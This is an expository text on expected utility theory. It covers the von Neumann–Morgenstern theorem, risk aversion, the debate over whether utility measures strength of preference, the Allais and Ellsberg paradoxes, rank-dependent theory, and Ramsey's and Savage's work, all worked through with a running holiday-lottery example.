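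The theorem needs the condition to hold in both directions, as "exactly when" requires. *Decision Theory* states only that if A ≽ B, then the mixture with A is at least as good as the mixture with B, which is too weak. For example, someone whose only possible holidays are the mountains and home might be indifferent between all lotteries with some chance of the mountains, however small, but prefer each of them to home for sure. Her preferences satisfy the one-way condition and the other three, but no average can reproduce them. The mountains would need a higher number than home, so the mountains for sure would have a higher average than a 1% chance of them, yet she is indifferent between the two.

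*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth condition, which other versions build into the definition of a lottery. The person must be indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities. If she has to win two coin tosses in a row to get the mountains, that must be as good to her as a single draw with a 25% chance.

### From matching lotteries to utilities

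Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and call any lottery between the best and the worst of them a ticket. A 60% ticket gives the best outcome with probability 60% and the worst otherwise. In the holiday example, the mountains are the best outcome and home is the worst.

1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. (If she is indifferent between them, she is indifferent between all the outcomes, and the same number will do for each.)
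2. A ticket with a higher chance is always better. Compare a 90% ticket with a 60% ticket. We can arrange the draws so that both give the mountains in the same 60% of cases and home in the same 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases the 90% ticket gives the mountains and the 60% ticket gives home. By independence, she prefers the 90% ticket because she prefers the mountains to home.
3. For each outcome X, continuity supplies a ticket that is exactly as good as X, and by step 2 there is only one. Let u(X) be its chance of the best outcome.
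4. Now take any lottery that gives outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace X₁ with its matching ticket. She is indifferent between the two, so by independence the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. Do the same for the other outcomes in turn.
5. The result can end only in the best outcome or the worst. Its overall chance of the best is p₁u(X₁) + … + pₙu(Xₙ), which is the average utility of the original lottery.
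6. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as the ticket whose chance equals the lottery's average utility. Since tickets with higher chances are better, she ranks lotteries by their average utility.

Independence produces the averaging in step 4 because it guarantees that the same ticket can replace the lake in every lottery, whatever the other prizes and their probabilities.

Conversely, preferences that rank gambles by average utility are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They are continuous because the average moves smoothly from u(C) to u(A) as p goes from 0 to 1. They satisfy independence because mixing A and B with the same C multiplies the difference between their averages by p, which leaves its sign unchanged.

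Suppose the person choosing among three holidays is indifferent between the lake for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of the mountains and a 20% chance of home. The lake then has a utility of 0.8. Her answer is enough to rank lotteries she hasn't been asked about. For example, suppose a travel agency's raffle offers a 20% chance of the mountains, 70% of the lake and 10% of home, while an airline's raffle offers a 75% chance of the mountains and 25% of home.

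| | Mountains (1) | Lake (0.8) | Home (0) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's raffle | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76 |
| Airline's raffle | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.75 |

She slightly prefers the agency's raffle. We can show this without using utilities by replacing the lake in that raffle with its matching ticket. A 70% chance of the lake becomes a 56% chance of the mountains and a 14% chance of home, so the whole raffle is as good as a 76% ticket, while the airline offers a 75% ticket. The argument applies even if she will take only one holiday in her life, because it doesn't depend on what would happen on average over many raffles.

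Outcomes that we add later can have utilities above 1 or below 0. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how to measure an outcome that is better than the mountains. If she is indifferent between the mountains for sure and an equal chance of a safari or home, then 1 = ½u(safari) + ½·0, so the safari has a utility of 2. The same method works for outcomes worse than home. If home is exactly as good to her as a 75% chance of the mountains and a 25% chance of a week of dental treatment, then 0 = 0.75 + 0.25u(dental treatment), so the dental treatment has a utility of −3. Sums of money have no natural best or worst, but we can set the scale by assigning 0 and 1 to any two unequal sums.

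The St Petersburg game lies outside this construction because it has infinitely many possible prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms force utility to have an upper limit is wrong if every lottery in the domain has finitely many prizes. Someone who ranks such lotteries by the average logarithm of her wealth meets all four conditions, and the logarithm has no upper limit. The claim is right once the domain includes games like Menger's. If her utility has no upper limit, some such game has an infinite average for her, and even a one-in-a-million chance of playing it would beat any fixed sum. This violates continuity, which requires some probability of playing that makes her indifferent between the gamble and the fixed sum.

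### Why only the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Choosing 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was a convention. Any other function whose average ranks lotteries in the same way differs from u only in that convention. To prove this, let v be such a function, and write B for the best outcome and W for the worst. Any outcome X is exactly as good as the ticket with chance u(X), so v has to give the two the same average:

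v(X) = u(X)·v(B) + (1 − u(X))·v(W) = [v(B) − v(W)]·u(X) + v(W).

This has the form v = au + b, where a is the positive number v(B) − v(W) and b is v(W). Conversely, multiplying every utility by a positive a and adding b does the same to every average, which leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged. So von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to positive affine transformations, which makes it cardinal. In the example, the difference in utility between home and the lake is always four times the difference between the lake and the mountains.

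Other increasing transformations, which made no difference in consumer theory, now change some choices. Squaring the holiday utilities keeps the mountains at 1 and home at 0 but moves the lake from 0.8 to 0.64. The agency's raffle then averages 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.648, below the airline's 0.75. The counting rule's 3, 2 and 1 also give the airline's raffle the higher average, 2.5 against 2.1. All three functions rank the holidays correctly, but only the one with the lake at 0.8 (or a positive affine transformation of it) ranks the raffles correctly.

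No transformation other than a positive affine one escapes this. By the proof above, it has to separate some outcome from its matching ticket, so it also reverses the choice between that outcome and a slightly better or slightly worse ticket. (The restriction applies to transforming utilities before averaging them. An increasing transformation of the finished averages leaves the ranking of lotteries alone.)

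A person's preferences over lotteries also don't determine how their utilities compare with someone else's. *Decision Theory* notes that two people can have identical preferences over all lotteries even if one thinks every option poor and the other finds some wonderful and some dreadful. Putting both people's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 gives each option the same number for both, but doesn't make it equally good for them.

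### Risk aversion and certainty equivalents

When the outcomes are sums of money, comparing the utility of the average sum with the average of the utilities shows a person's attitude to risk. She is risk-averse if she prefers a certain payout to any lottery with that payout as its average. Her utility function is then concave in money, so its graph lies above every line segment that joins two of its points. For a coin toss between two sums, the average utility is the height of the segment's midpoint, and the utility of the average sum is the height of the curve directly above it. She is indifferent to risk if the graph is a straight line, and seeks risk if the graph bends the other way.

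The lake's utility of 0.8 gives no information about risk aversion in this sense, because no holiday is halfway between the mountains and home in the way that 100 ducats is halfway between 50 and 150.

Bernoulli gave an example with those sums. Two players who own 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair game, so each will end up with 50 or 150. Under logarithmic utility the average is

½ ln 50 + ½ ln 150 = ln √(50 × 150) ≈ ln 86.6.

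Having 86.6 ducats for sure is as good as playing. This sum is the lottery's certainty equivalent, and the risk premium is the average payout minus this sum, or 13.4 ducats. A player who owned 200 ducats and staked the same 50 would have a certainty equivalent of √(150 × 250), or 193.6, and a premium of only 6.4. Both players lower their expected utility by entering a fair game. Bernoulli called this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether".

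Bernoulli used the same calculation to explain why insurance can benefit both sides. In his example, a Petersburg merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam, and five ships in a hundred sink on the way. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is only 500. Bernoulli found that the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and that a person with more than about 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it. The merchant and the insurer face the same odds and have the same utility function, but losing 10,000 rubles would take the merchant to a much steeper part of it.

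To compare how risk-averse people are, we need a measure of how sharply the utility curve bends. The second derivative u″ won't do by itself, because doubling all the utilities doubles it without changing any choice. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, working separately in the 1960s, divided it by the slope:

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

An affine transformation multiplies u″ and u′ by the same constant, which cancels in their ratio. The coefficient also gives the approximate premium for a small risk. Suppose a person has wealth x and faces a fair gamble with variance σ² (the average squared gain or loss). The gamble changes her average utility by about ½σ²u″(x), which is negative if u is concave. Paying a premium π to avoid it lowers her utility by about πu′(x). These losses are equal when π ≈ ½σ²A(x).

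For logarithmic utility, u′ is 1/x and u″ is −1/x², so A(x) is 1/x. Bernoulli's gamble has a variance of 50², or 2,500. At a wealth of 100 ducats the formula gives a premium of 12.5, against the exact 13.4, and at 200 it gives 6.25 against 6.35. The formula is more accurate for the richer player because the stake is smaller relative to her wealth. Multiplying A(x) by x gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which for the logarithm is 1 at every level of wealth. For a person with this utility function, staking half of her wealth on a fair toss is as bad as losing 13.4% of her wealth for certain, whether she owns 100 ducats or 100,000.

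Diminishing marginal utility thus regains a definite meaning. In consumer theory, renumbering the indifference curves could make it disappear, but a concave von Neumann–Morgenstern function stays concave under any positive affine transformation. Its concavity represents a person's caution about gambles, whatever the cause, whereas Bernoulli treated the diminishing usefulness of money as a fact about people and used it to explain their caution.

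### What the theorem defines

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected economists to feel that the result was too strong for such modest assumptions. They answered that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing whose mathematical expectation can legitimately be taken. A reader of Bernoulli could agree that money has logarithmic utility and still ask why anyone should average it. That question does not arise in the same form for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 0.8, because the number comes from an 80% ticket. Someone who objects to the averaging has to object to one of the conditions on preferences.

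The definition still has content, because for some people no such number exists. Once the person has matched the lake with an 80% ticket, the theorem implies that she prefers the agency's raffle to the airline's. If she instead prefers the airline's, her preferences violate at least one of the conditions, and no utilities for the three holidays will fit them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the method as applying the rule of expected utility backwards, from choices to utilities. It compares this to measuring any quantity we cannot observe directly, which requires an assumption about how the quantity relates to something we can observe.

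Jacob Marschak's *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) also defined utility as the quantity whose expectation a rational person maximises. Marschak showed that his four postulates permit gambling but not a "love of danger". A person with a convex utility function for money accepts unfair bets and still satisfies all four postulates. But suppose she enjoys suspense so much that she prefers a 99% chance of the mountains, with a 1% chance of home, to the mountains for sure. No utilities for the holidays can reproduce that preference, since an average cannot exceed the highest number in it. We could include the suspense in the outcomes by treating "the mountains after a draw" as a different holiday from "the mountains", but that changes the function's domain and gives her more comparisons to make.

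In the construction, the person only states which lotteries she prefers, and an observer calculates the utilities from those preferences. Like the theorems about rankings, this theorem does not imply that anyone consults the function. On this definition, the agency's raffle has the higher expected utility because she prefers it, so it would be a mistake to explain her preference by its expected utility.

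Some philosophers, beginning with David Lewis in the 1970s, take the formula as a precise version of the everyday idea that people act on their desires and beliefs, with utilities standing for desires and probabilities for beliefs. Moscati considers this debatable, partly because it is unclear that the utility function captures desires and partly because the required multiplications and additions may not be as simple as they look. He treats expected utility as an "as-if" model, in which people choose as if they were maximising an average, whatever goes on in their minds.

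## Whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures strength of preference

The person with three holidays is indifferent between the lake and a gamble with an 80% chance of the mountains and a 20% chance of home. With home at 0 and the mountains at 1, her von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility for the lake is therefore 0.8. Suppose she also tells us, without considering gambles, that the lake is as big an improvement on home as the mountains are on the lake. This puts the lake at 0.5 on a scale with the same endpoints. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary on each scale, and the endpoints fix both, so rescaling can't turn 0.8 into 0.5. Economists have called each of these numbers cardinal utility, and since the 1940s they have disagreed about whether the 0.8 is evidence of how strongly she prefers one holiday to another.

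### Cardinal utility without gambles

Comparisons of steps had a theory of their own before the vNM theorem. Ragnar Frisch in 1926, Oskar Lange in 1934 and Franz Alt in 1936 all worked on it, and Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet published a set of axioms in 1955. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, surveys the conditions under which there is a function v such that the step from w to x is at least as large as the step from y to z exactly when

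v(x) − v(w) ≥ v(z) − v(y).

The person's ranking of steps must be complete and transitive, and reversing two steps must reverse their order. The key condition is that steps add up. If the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from a′ to b′, and the step from b to c at least as large as the step from b′ to c′, then the step from a to c must be at least as large as the step from a′ to c′. (For a finite set of options, one needs similar conditions for sums of any length.)

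With few options, the comparisons can leave some of the numbers undetermined. If she had said only that the step from home to the lake was larger, any number for the lake between 0.5 and 1 would fit. The comparisons fix v up to a positive affine transformation when every pair of options has another halfway between them, as with sums of money, and no step is infinitely larger than another.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that ordinary choices among bundles can also yield a cardinal scale, provided that total utility is a sum of separate utilities for each good. When at least three goods matter to the person, the key condition is independence among goods. If two bundles contain the same amounts of some goods, her preference between them must not depend on what those amounts are. In Fishburn's example, a person's utility for two dinners cannot be a sum of separate utilities for each dinner, because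 she wants lobster tomorrow if she has steak tonight, but steak tomorrow if she has lobster tonight.

With two goods, independence is too weak to ensure that utility is a sum. We also need the condition that if (a, q) ≽ (b, r) and (b, p) ≽ (c, q), then (a, p) ≽ (c, r). This is necessary because, if utility is a sum, adding the two inequalities cancels the terms for b and q. Given continuity and enough variation in each good, the separate utilities are then unique up to multiplying both by the same positive constant and adding any constant to each.

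The functions √(xy), ln x + ln y and x²y² all represent one person's preferences over x lake days and y mountain days. Requiring utility to be additive would select ln x + ln y, the only one of the three that is a sum. She is indifferent between (1, 4) and (2, 2), and between (2, 4) and (4, 2), so going from one lake day to two compensates her for having two mountain days instead of four, and so does going from two lake days to four. The two changes are therefore equal steps on the additive scale. But this equality reflects which exchanges she would accept, and she might still feel that the first extra lake day made more difference to her than the next two together.

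Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, make the same objection to measuring strength of preference by willingness to pay. The method works only if how strongly a person prefers one holiday to another does not depend on how much money she has left, and how strongly she prefers one sum of money to another does not depend on which holiday she takes.

Gambles therefore give a third cardinal scale, which may differ from the other two. In Fishburn's example, a person feels that going from $10,000 to $30,000 is at least as big a step as going from nothing to $10,000, but prefers $10,000 for certain to an even chance of $30,000 or nothing.

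### The debate of 1944–1955

Von Neumann and Morgenstern can be read either way. They wrote in several places that their utilities make it possible to order differences, but in a footnote in their book they described such language as "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion" and no part of their axioms. In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) interprets them as having hoped for a single notion of utility that would serve all of economics, but not as claiming to have found it.

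The economist Dennis Robertson thought that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measured the same thing as the older concept of utility. Milton Friedman distinguished the two, according to Peden's *Measuring Utility*, a review of Moscati's book of the same name. Friedman used U for the utility of choices under certainty and u for the function that predicts choices under risk. On this view, u could be cardinal while U remained ordinal, because u was only a tool for predicting choices.

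The distinction affects how to interpret a curve that Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1948. To account for people buying both insurance and lottery tickets, they gave the utility of money a concave stretch followed by a convex one. If the curve measures strength of preference, each extra dollar over the convex stretch matters more to people than the last. On Friedman's reading, the convex stretch only describes which gambles they accept. Paul Samuelson did not think the curve explained even that. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), he replied that one could learn as much about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal.

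*How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) describes how Samuelson wrote three papers against the vNM axioms in April and May 1950 but firmly supported expected utility by 1952. His correspondence with Savage, Friedman and Jacob Marschak changed his mind during the summer of 1950. He came to accept independence between lotteries because only one outcome of a lottery can occur. This is a reason for a rational person to satisfy the axioms, but it leaves open whether the resulting numbers measure strength of preference.

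By the mid-1950s most economists thought that von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility did not measure strength of preference. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that classical measurable utility and vNM utility were different concepts with the same name. William Baumol, at first a critic of the vNM index, later called it "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", because its purpose is to predict how a person ranks lotteries.

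Kenneth Arrow gave the shortest argument for this view in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Instead of the vNM scale we could use its square, and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of her utility. The lake then has 0.64 instead of 0.8. For the travel agency's raffle, with a 20% chance of the mountains, 70% of the lake and 10% of home, the new rule gives

0.2 × √1 + 0.7 × √0.64 + 0.1 × √0 = 0.76,

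which is the same as before. Every other lottery also keeps its value, so her choices fit both descriptions equally well.

We could equally start from her judgement that the lake is halfway between the other two holidays, which gives it a strength of preference of 0.5. Since 0.5 to the power 0.32 is about 0.8, she ranks lotteries among the three holidays as if she raised each strength of preference to that power and then took the probability-weighted average. The theorem singles out 0.8 only once we have decided to average utilities without transforming them first.

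Measuring length involves a similar decision. We could record the square of every length if we used a more complicated rule than addition for rods laid end to end, and nobody concludes from this that length is unreal. So vNM utility may still measure strength of preference, but Arrow's argument does show that the theorem alone does not establish this.

### Separating strength of preference from attitude to risk

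One response is to accept both of her numbers as measures of different things. Dyer and Sarin write vNM utility, u, as a function of strength of preference, v, so that u(x) = f(v(x)). For the person choosing a holiday, f maps 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The curvature of f then represents her attitude to risk itself, apart from how much she likes the outcomes.

In an example from Dyer and Sarin, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The usual definition makes her risk-averse, because the gamble gives four oranges on average. But if going from none to three is as big a step for her as going from three to eight, they call her relatively risk-neutral, because her indifference comes from how she values oranges and not from her attitude to risk itself.

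For sums of money, differentiating u(x) = f(v(x)) twice splits the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion into two parts:

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−f″/f′).

The −v″/v′ term measures how fast the value of extra money falls as she gets richer, and the other term measures her aversion to risk once that decline is accounted for. The two terms can have opposite signs. For example, if v(x) is √x and she ranks lotteries by their average payout, then f(v) is v², so she seeks risk just enough to offset the diminishing value of money.

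If f could be any increasing function, this would be little more than a relabelling. David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative attitude to risk should be constant, which for a risk-averse person makes f(v) a positive affine transformation of −e^(−kv) for some positive k. With the lake's two numbers, k is about 2.8. Suppose she also judges a weekend camping trip to be a quarter of the way from home to the mountains. Its vNM utility should then be 0.53, so she should be indifferent between the trip and a gamble with a 53% chance of the mountains and otherwise staying home. Dyer and Sarin also conjectured that a person's relative attitude to risk is the same whatever the outcomes are. If so, an analyst could find f by asking a car buyer about gambles on price, then use it for the car's appearance, where questions about gambles make little sense.

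John Harsanyi held that f, the function relating strength of preference to vNM utility, should be a straight line, so that preferences between lotteries depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes. Rakesh Sarin showed that this requires a further condition: how the person compares changes from one outcome to another in one state of the world must not depend on what they would get in the other states. This condition resembles the independence axiom but concerns strength of preference, so it does not follow from the vNM axioms.

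Many economists rejected the separation because they thought v had no content. Wakker collects their statements. Savage described riskless utility as "now almost obsolete", Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook listed interpreting vNM utility as strength of preference as a fallacy. The objection is strong if only choices count as evidence, because the person would make the same choices among holidays and lotteries if she had put the lake at 0.3. Dyer and Sarin concede that observing choices cannot verify introspective answers.

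Some theorists tried to measure strength of preference through choices, for example by asking how many hours a person would work to get one holiday rather than another. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, reply that such methods beg the question, because they assume that an hour's work is equally burdensome whichever holiday the person takes. That is the kind of separability that makes utility cardinal in the first place.

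The objection goes too far if it means she could give any answers at all. Her comparisons of steps can contradict one another, and a restriction such as Bell and Raiffa's connects them to gambles she has not yet considered. Experiments can test whether people's answers fit their choices, but only with a theory of choice that fits how people gamble.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais, who thought that riskless cardinal utility was meaningful, devised the best-known evidence that people violate expected utility. He and Savage argued over independence at a colloquium in Paris in 1952. In the choices that Allais published the next year, the prizes are in millions of francs, and we can present them as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

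| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of 500 million looks better than an 11% chance of 100 million. No vNM utility fits both preferences. Preferring A to B requires

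u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The table shows how this violates independence. A and B differ only on the first 11 tickets, where C and D differ in the same way. The other 89 tickets give the same prize under A as under B, and the same prize under C as under D, so by independence they should not affect either choice. Savage at first chose A and D, but after setting out the tickets this way, he decided that choosing D had been a mistake.

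Allais did not think that choices contradicting expected utility were mistakes. *Expected utility*, an essay on the economist John Quiggin's website, explains that he wanted a theory with a cardinal utility for outcomes under certainty and a separate account of a person's attitude to risk. Dyer and Sarin's separation cannot provide such a theory, because f(v) is still a vNM utility and the choices contradict every vNM utility. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute could shift from independence to transitivity and to the principle that only the overall probabilities of the outcomes matter.

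### Weights on probabilities

Another way to separate the two is to transform the probabilities rather than the utilities. Psychologists in the 1950s weighted each outcome's probability separately, but this can favour a lottery that is worse in every respect. Suppose a 10% chance has a weight of 0.15 and a 1% chance has a weight of 0.05. Replacing a 10% chance of €100 with ten separate 1% chances, each of a slightly different sum just below €100, would then raise the total weight from 0.15 to 0.5.

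Quiggin's rank-dependent theory of 1982 avoids this by transforming the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. List the outcomes from best to worst as x₁, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, with P₀ = 0. The value of the lottery is the sum of

[w(Pᵢ) − w(Pᵢ₋₁)] × U(xᵢ)

over all the outcomes, where w increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(P) = P, this is expected utility.

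The theory can fit both of the common Allais preferences. Utility can be scaled so that U(0) = 0 and U(500) = 1. If U(100) = 0.5 and w(P) = P², then A is worth 0.5 and B about 0.495, while C is worth about 0.006 and D is worth 0.01. Both preferences fit because, with this w, raising a chance from 99% to certainty adds 0.0199 to its weight, whereas raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also uses rank-dependent weights, but it measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, with separate weights for each and a steeper curve for losses. For lotteries with two prizes and no losses, it agrees with rank-dependent theory.

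Both theories describe how people choose. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a rank-dependent rule, which she called risk-weighted expected utility, as rational. Under this rule, a gamble with two outcomes is worth the utility of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference between their utilities, where p is the chance of the better one. Buchak takes utility to be how much a person values the outcomes, and r to be how much weight they give to a chance of doing better than the worst.

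On this account, the person's two statements about the lake are consistent. Her utility for the lake can be 0.5 even though she values it the same as an 80% ticket, as long as r(0.8) = 0.5. The function r represents her caution, so her utilities no longer have to represent all of her attitude to risk. Utility is still cardinal, but she doesn't rank lotteries by its expected value.

That one matching ticket does not determine how to divide her attitude between U and r, because a utility of 0.8 with r(0.8) = 0.8 fits it equally well. Separating U from r requires more comparisons.

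Wakker favours the rank-dependent approach because it allows a single utility for both risky and riskless uses, but he also points out a defect. A small change to an outcome does not affect the weights unless it changes the ranking of outcomes, in which case the weights can change abruptly.

### Experiments on riskless and risky utility

Early comparisons of riskless and risky utility assumed expected utility, and often found that the two differed. In one experiment the two functions were the same in only three of 29 cases. Only ten cases showed relative risk aversion, meaning more caution than strength of preference alone would imply, so the differences were not simply due to added caution. But such results are hard to interpret, because methods that should all yield the same vNM utility also give different results. Moscati, in *More Light on Measuring Utility*, counts this inconsistency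 among the main problems of measuring utility by experiment.

Abdellaoui and colleagues designed an experiment that does not depend on expected utility. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and excluded three who gave erratic answers. One set of questions used gambles. Each student first named a sum t₁ that made these two gambles equally good:

- a one-third chance of t₁ francs, and otherwise 1,000
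- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000

The next question replaced the 5,000 francs with t₁ to find a larger sum, t₂, and so on up to t₆. In every question, an increase in the larger prize makes up for losing the same 1,000 francs in the other two thirds of cases. The increases must therefore be equal steps in utility, whatever weight the student gives to a one-third chance.

The other set of questions had no gambles. The students compared changes, such as one from 5,000 to 6,800 francs and one from 6,800 to 14,800, and said which was more important to them. From these answers the experimenters found sums separated by steps that each student judged equal to the step from 5,000 francs to t₁. The average sums were:

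| Utility | From gambles (francs) | From judged differences (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the gambles) |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.118 to 0.211.

To check that the design could detect a difference, the experimenters also asked 34 of the students what certain sum was as good as a two-thirds chance of t₆ and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility this sum has a utility of two thirds, but the sum with that utility in the first set of gambles was 18,023 francs, a highly significant difference. Answers to similar questions with a one-third chance of t₆ agreed with the first set. So under expected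 utility, these students' utilities for money depended on the probability used in the question.

When the utilities were calculated using prospect theory, those from all four methods no longer differed significantly (p = 0.6). The calculation used weights from earlier studies, which had found that people typically give a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51 and a one-third chance a weight of about one third. Abdellaoui (2007), the published version, notes that Stalmeier and Bezembinder had reported in 1999 a similar agreement for health outcomes.

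The utility that matched the students' judged differences was therefore the U of prospect theory, which coincided with vNM utility only for questions whose probabilities people do not distort. The evidence for the match is also limited, because the choices were hypothetical, the sample was small, and finding no significant difference does not establish that two functions are equal. From the second step on, every average from judged differences was higher than the one from gambles, by 12% at the top. The experimenters attribute this to the way the questions reused the first step. They also tried a method in which students adjusted probabilities instead of sums of money. Its results partly disagreed with the others under expected utility, and correcting them with prospect theory made the disagreement larger.

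## Utility when probabilities are the agent's own

The lake's utility of 0.8 came from a gamble with known odds, but most real choices come without them. Suppose the person likes the lake exactly as much as a deal that sends her to the mountains if a certain candidate wins an election and leaves her at home otherwise. With home at 0 and the mountains at 1, the lake's utility equals her probability that the candidate will win. This gives us one equation with two unknowns, so both numbers could be 0.8, or both could be 0.5. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes the task as separating what her beliefs and her desires each contribute to her choices.

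### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to do this in 1926 by measuring one belief before knowing any utilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the method, which works as follows for the three holidays.

1. Find a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself, such as that the number of stars is even. Whatever else she gets, she is indifferent to whether it is true.
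2. Offer her "the mountains if even, home if odd" or "home if even, the mountains if odd". If she is indifferent between these deals, and p is her probability for "even", then p = 1 − p, so p is ½. The two deals have the same prizes, so it doesn't matter how much better one prize is than the other.
3. Use this proposition as a fair coin. If a city break is exactly as good as "the mountains if even, home if odd", its utility is 0.5. A holiday that matches "the mountains if even, the city break if odd" has 0.75. Further halving closes in on the lake's 0.8.
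4. Go back to the election. If the city break is as good to her as "the lake if the candidate wins, home otherwise", then 0.8 times her probability of a win is 0.5, so that probability is 0.625.

In general, if she is indifferent between a and "b if X, c otherwise", her probability for X is

(u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

Ramsey listed eight axioms under which her preferences determine her probabilities completely and her utilities up to a positive affine transformation, though he did not prove the theorem in full. Some of the axioms only guarantee that the method has what it needs, such as a proposition of the right kind that she thinks is as likely true as false, and a reward halfway in value between any two others. Rationality does not obviously require a person to have these. The last step also assumes that the lake is as good to her whichever candidate wins.

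### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, built a more general theory from three ingredients. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome, which Savage called a consequence, is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In his example, somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

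| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

The theory starts from the cook's preferences between acts. The task is to find probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes that together reproduce those preferences.

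Savage's best-known condition is the sure-thing principle. He introduced it with a businessman who is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. The formal version concerns pairs of acts that agree in some states:

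| | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Mountains | Home |
| Plan B | Lake | Home |
| Plan C | Mountains | City break |
| Plan D | Lake | City break |

A person who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, because the plans in each pair differ only if it rains, and the difference is the same in both pairs. This is the independence condition for lotteries, restated without probabilities, and the Allais choices violate it for the same reason.

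Daniel Ellsberg attacked the principle in 1961 with bets on the contents of urns. One urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies that it is less likely, so no probabilities fit both. Savage regarded his axioms as a way to check his own decisions for consistency, so other people's violations did not refute them. Yet Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, finds that even in private letters Savage never denied deliberately violating them when faced with Ellsberg's urns.

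The remaining axioms let an observer infer beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather win a holiday if it rains than if it is sunny presumably thinks rain is more likely. For this inference to hold, learning the weather must not change how she ranks the outcomes, and the size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on. She must also prefer some acts to others. Finally, if she prefers one act to another, the states must be divisible into finitely many events so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them would not affect her preference. Including a long series of coin tosses in the description of each state meets this requirement.

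Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy these conditions ranks acts by

P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …,

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. (With infinitely many states, the sum runs over events on which the outcome is the same.) There is exactly one such probability function P, and u is unique up to positive affine transformations. The proof finds the probabilities first. Imagine dividing the possibilities into 1,000 events that she considers equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 623 of them together, but would rather bet on 624 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.623 and 0.624. Once she has probabilities for events, acts work like lotteries, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument supplies the utilities.

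In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter way to derive utilities and probabilities from preferences by allowing outcomes to be lotteries with known probabilities. For example, the prize for a bet on a horse race might be a spin of a fair roulette wheel. Preferences among the known lotteries determine the agent's utilities, and each of her probabilities can then be found from one comparison. If she finds "the mountains if it rains, home otherwise" exactly as good as a lottery with a 50% chance of the mountains and a 50% chance of home, her probability of rain is ½.

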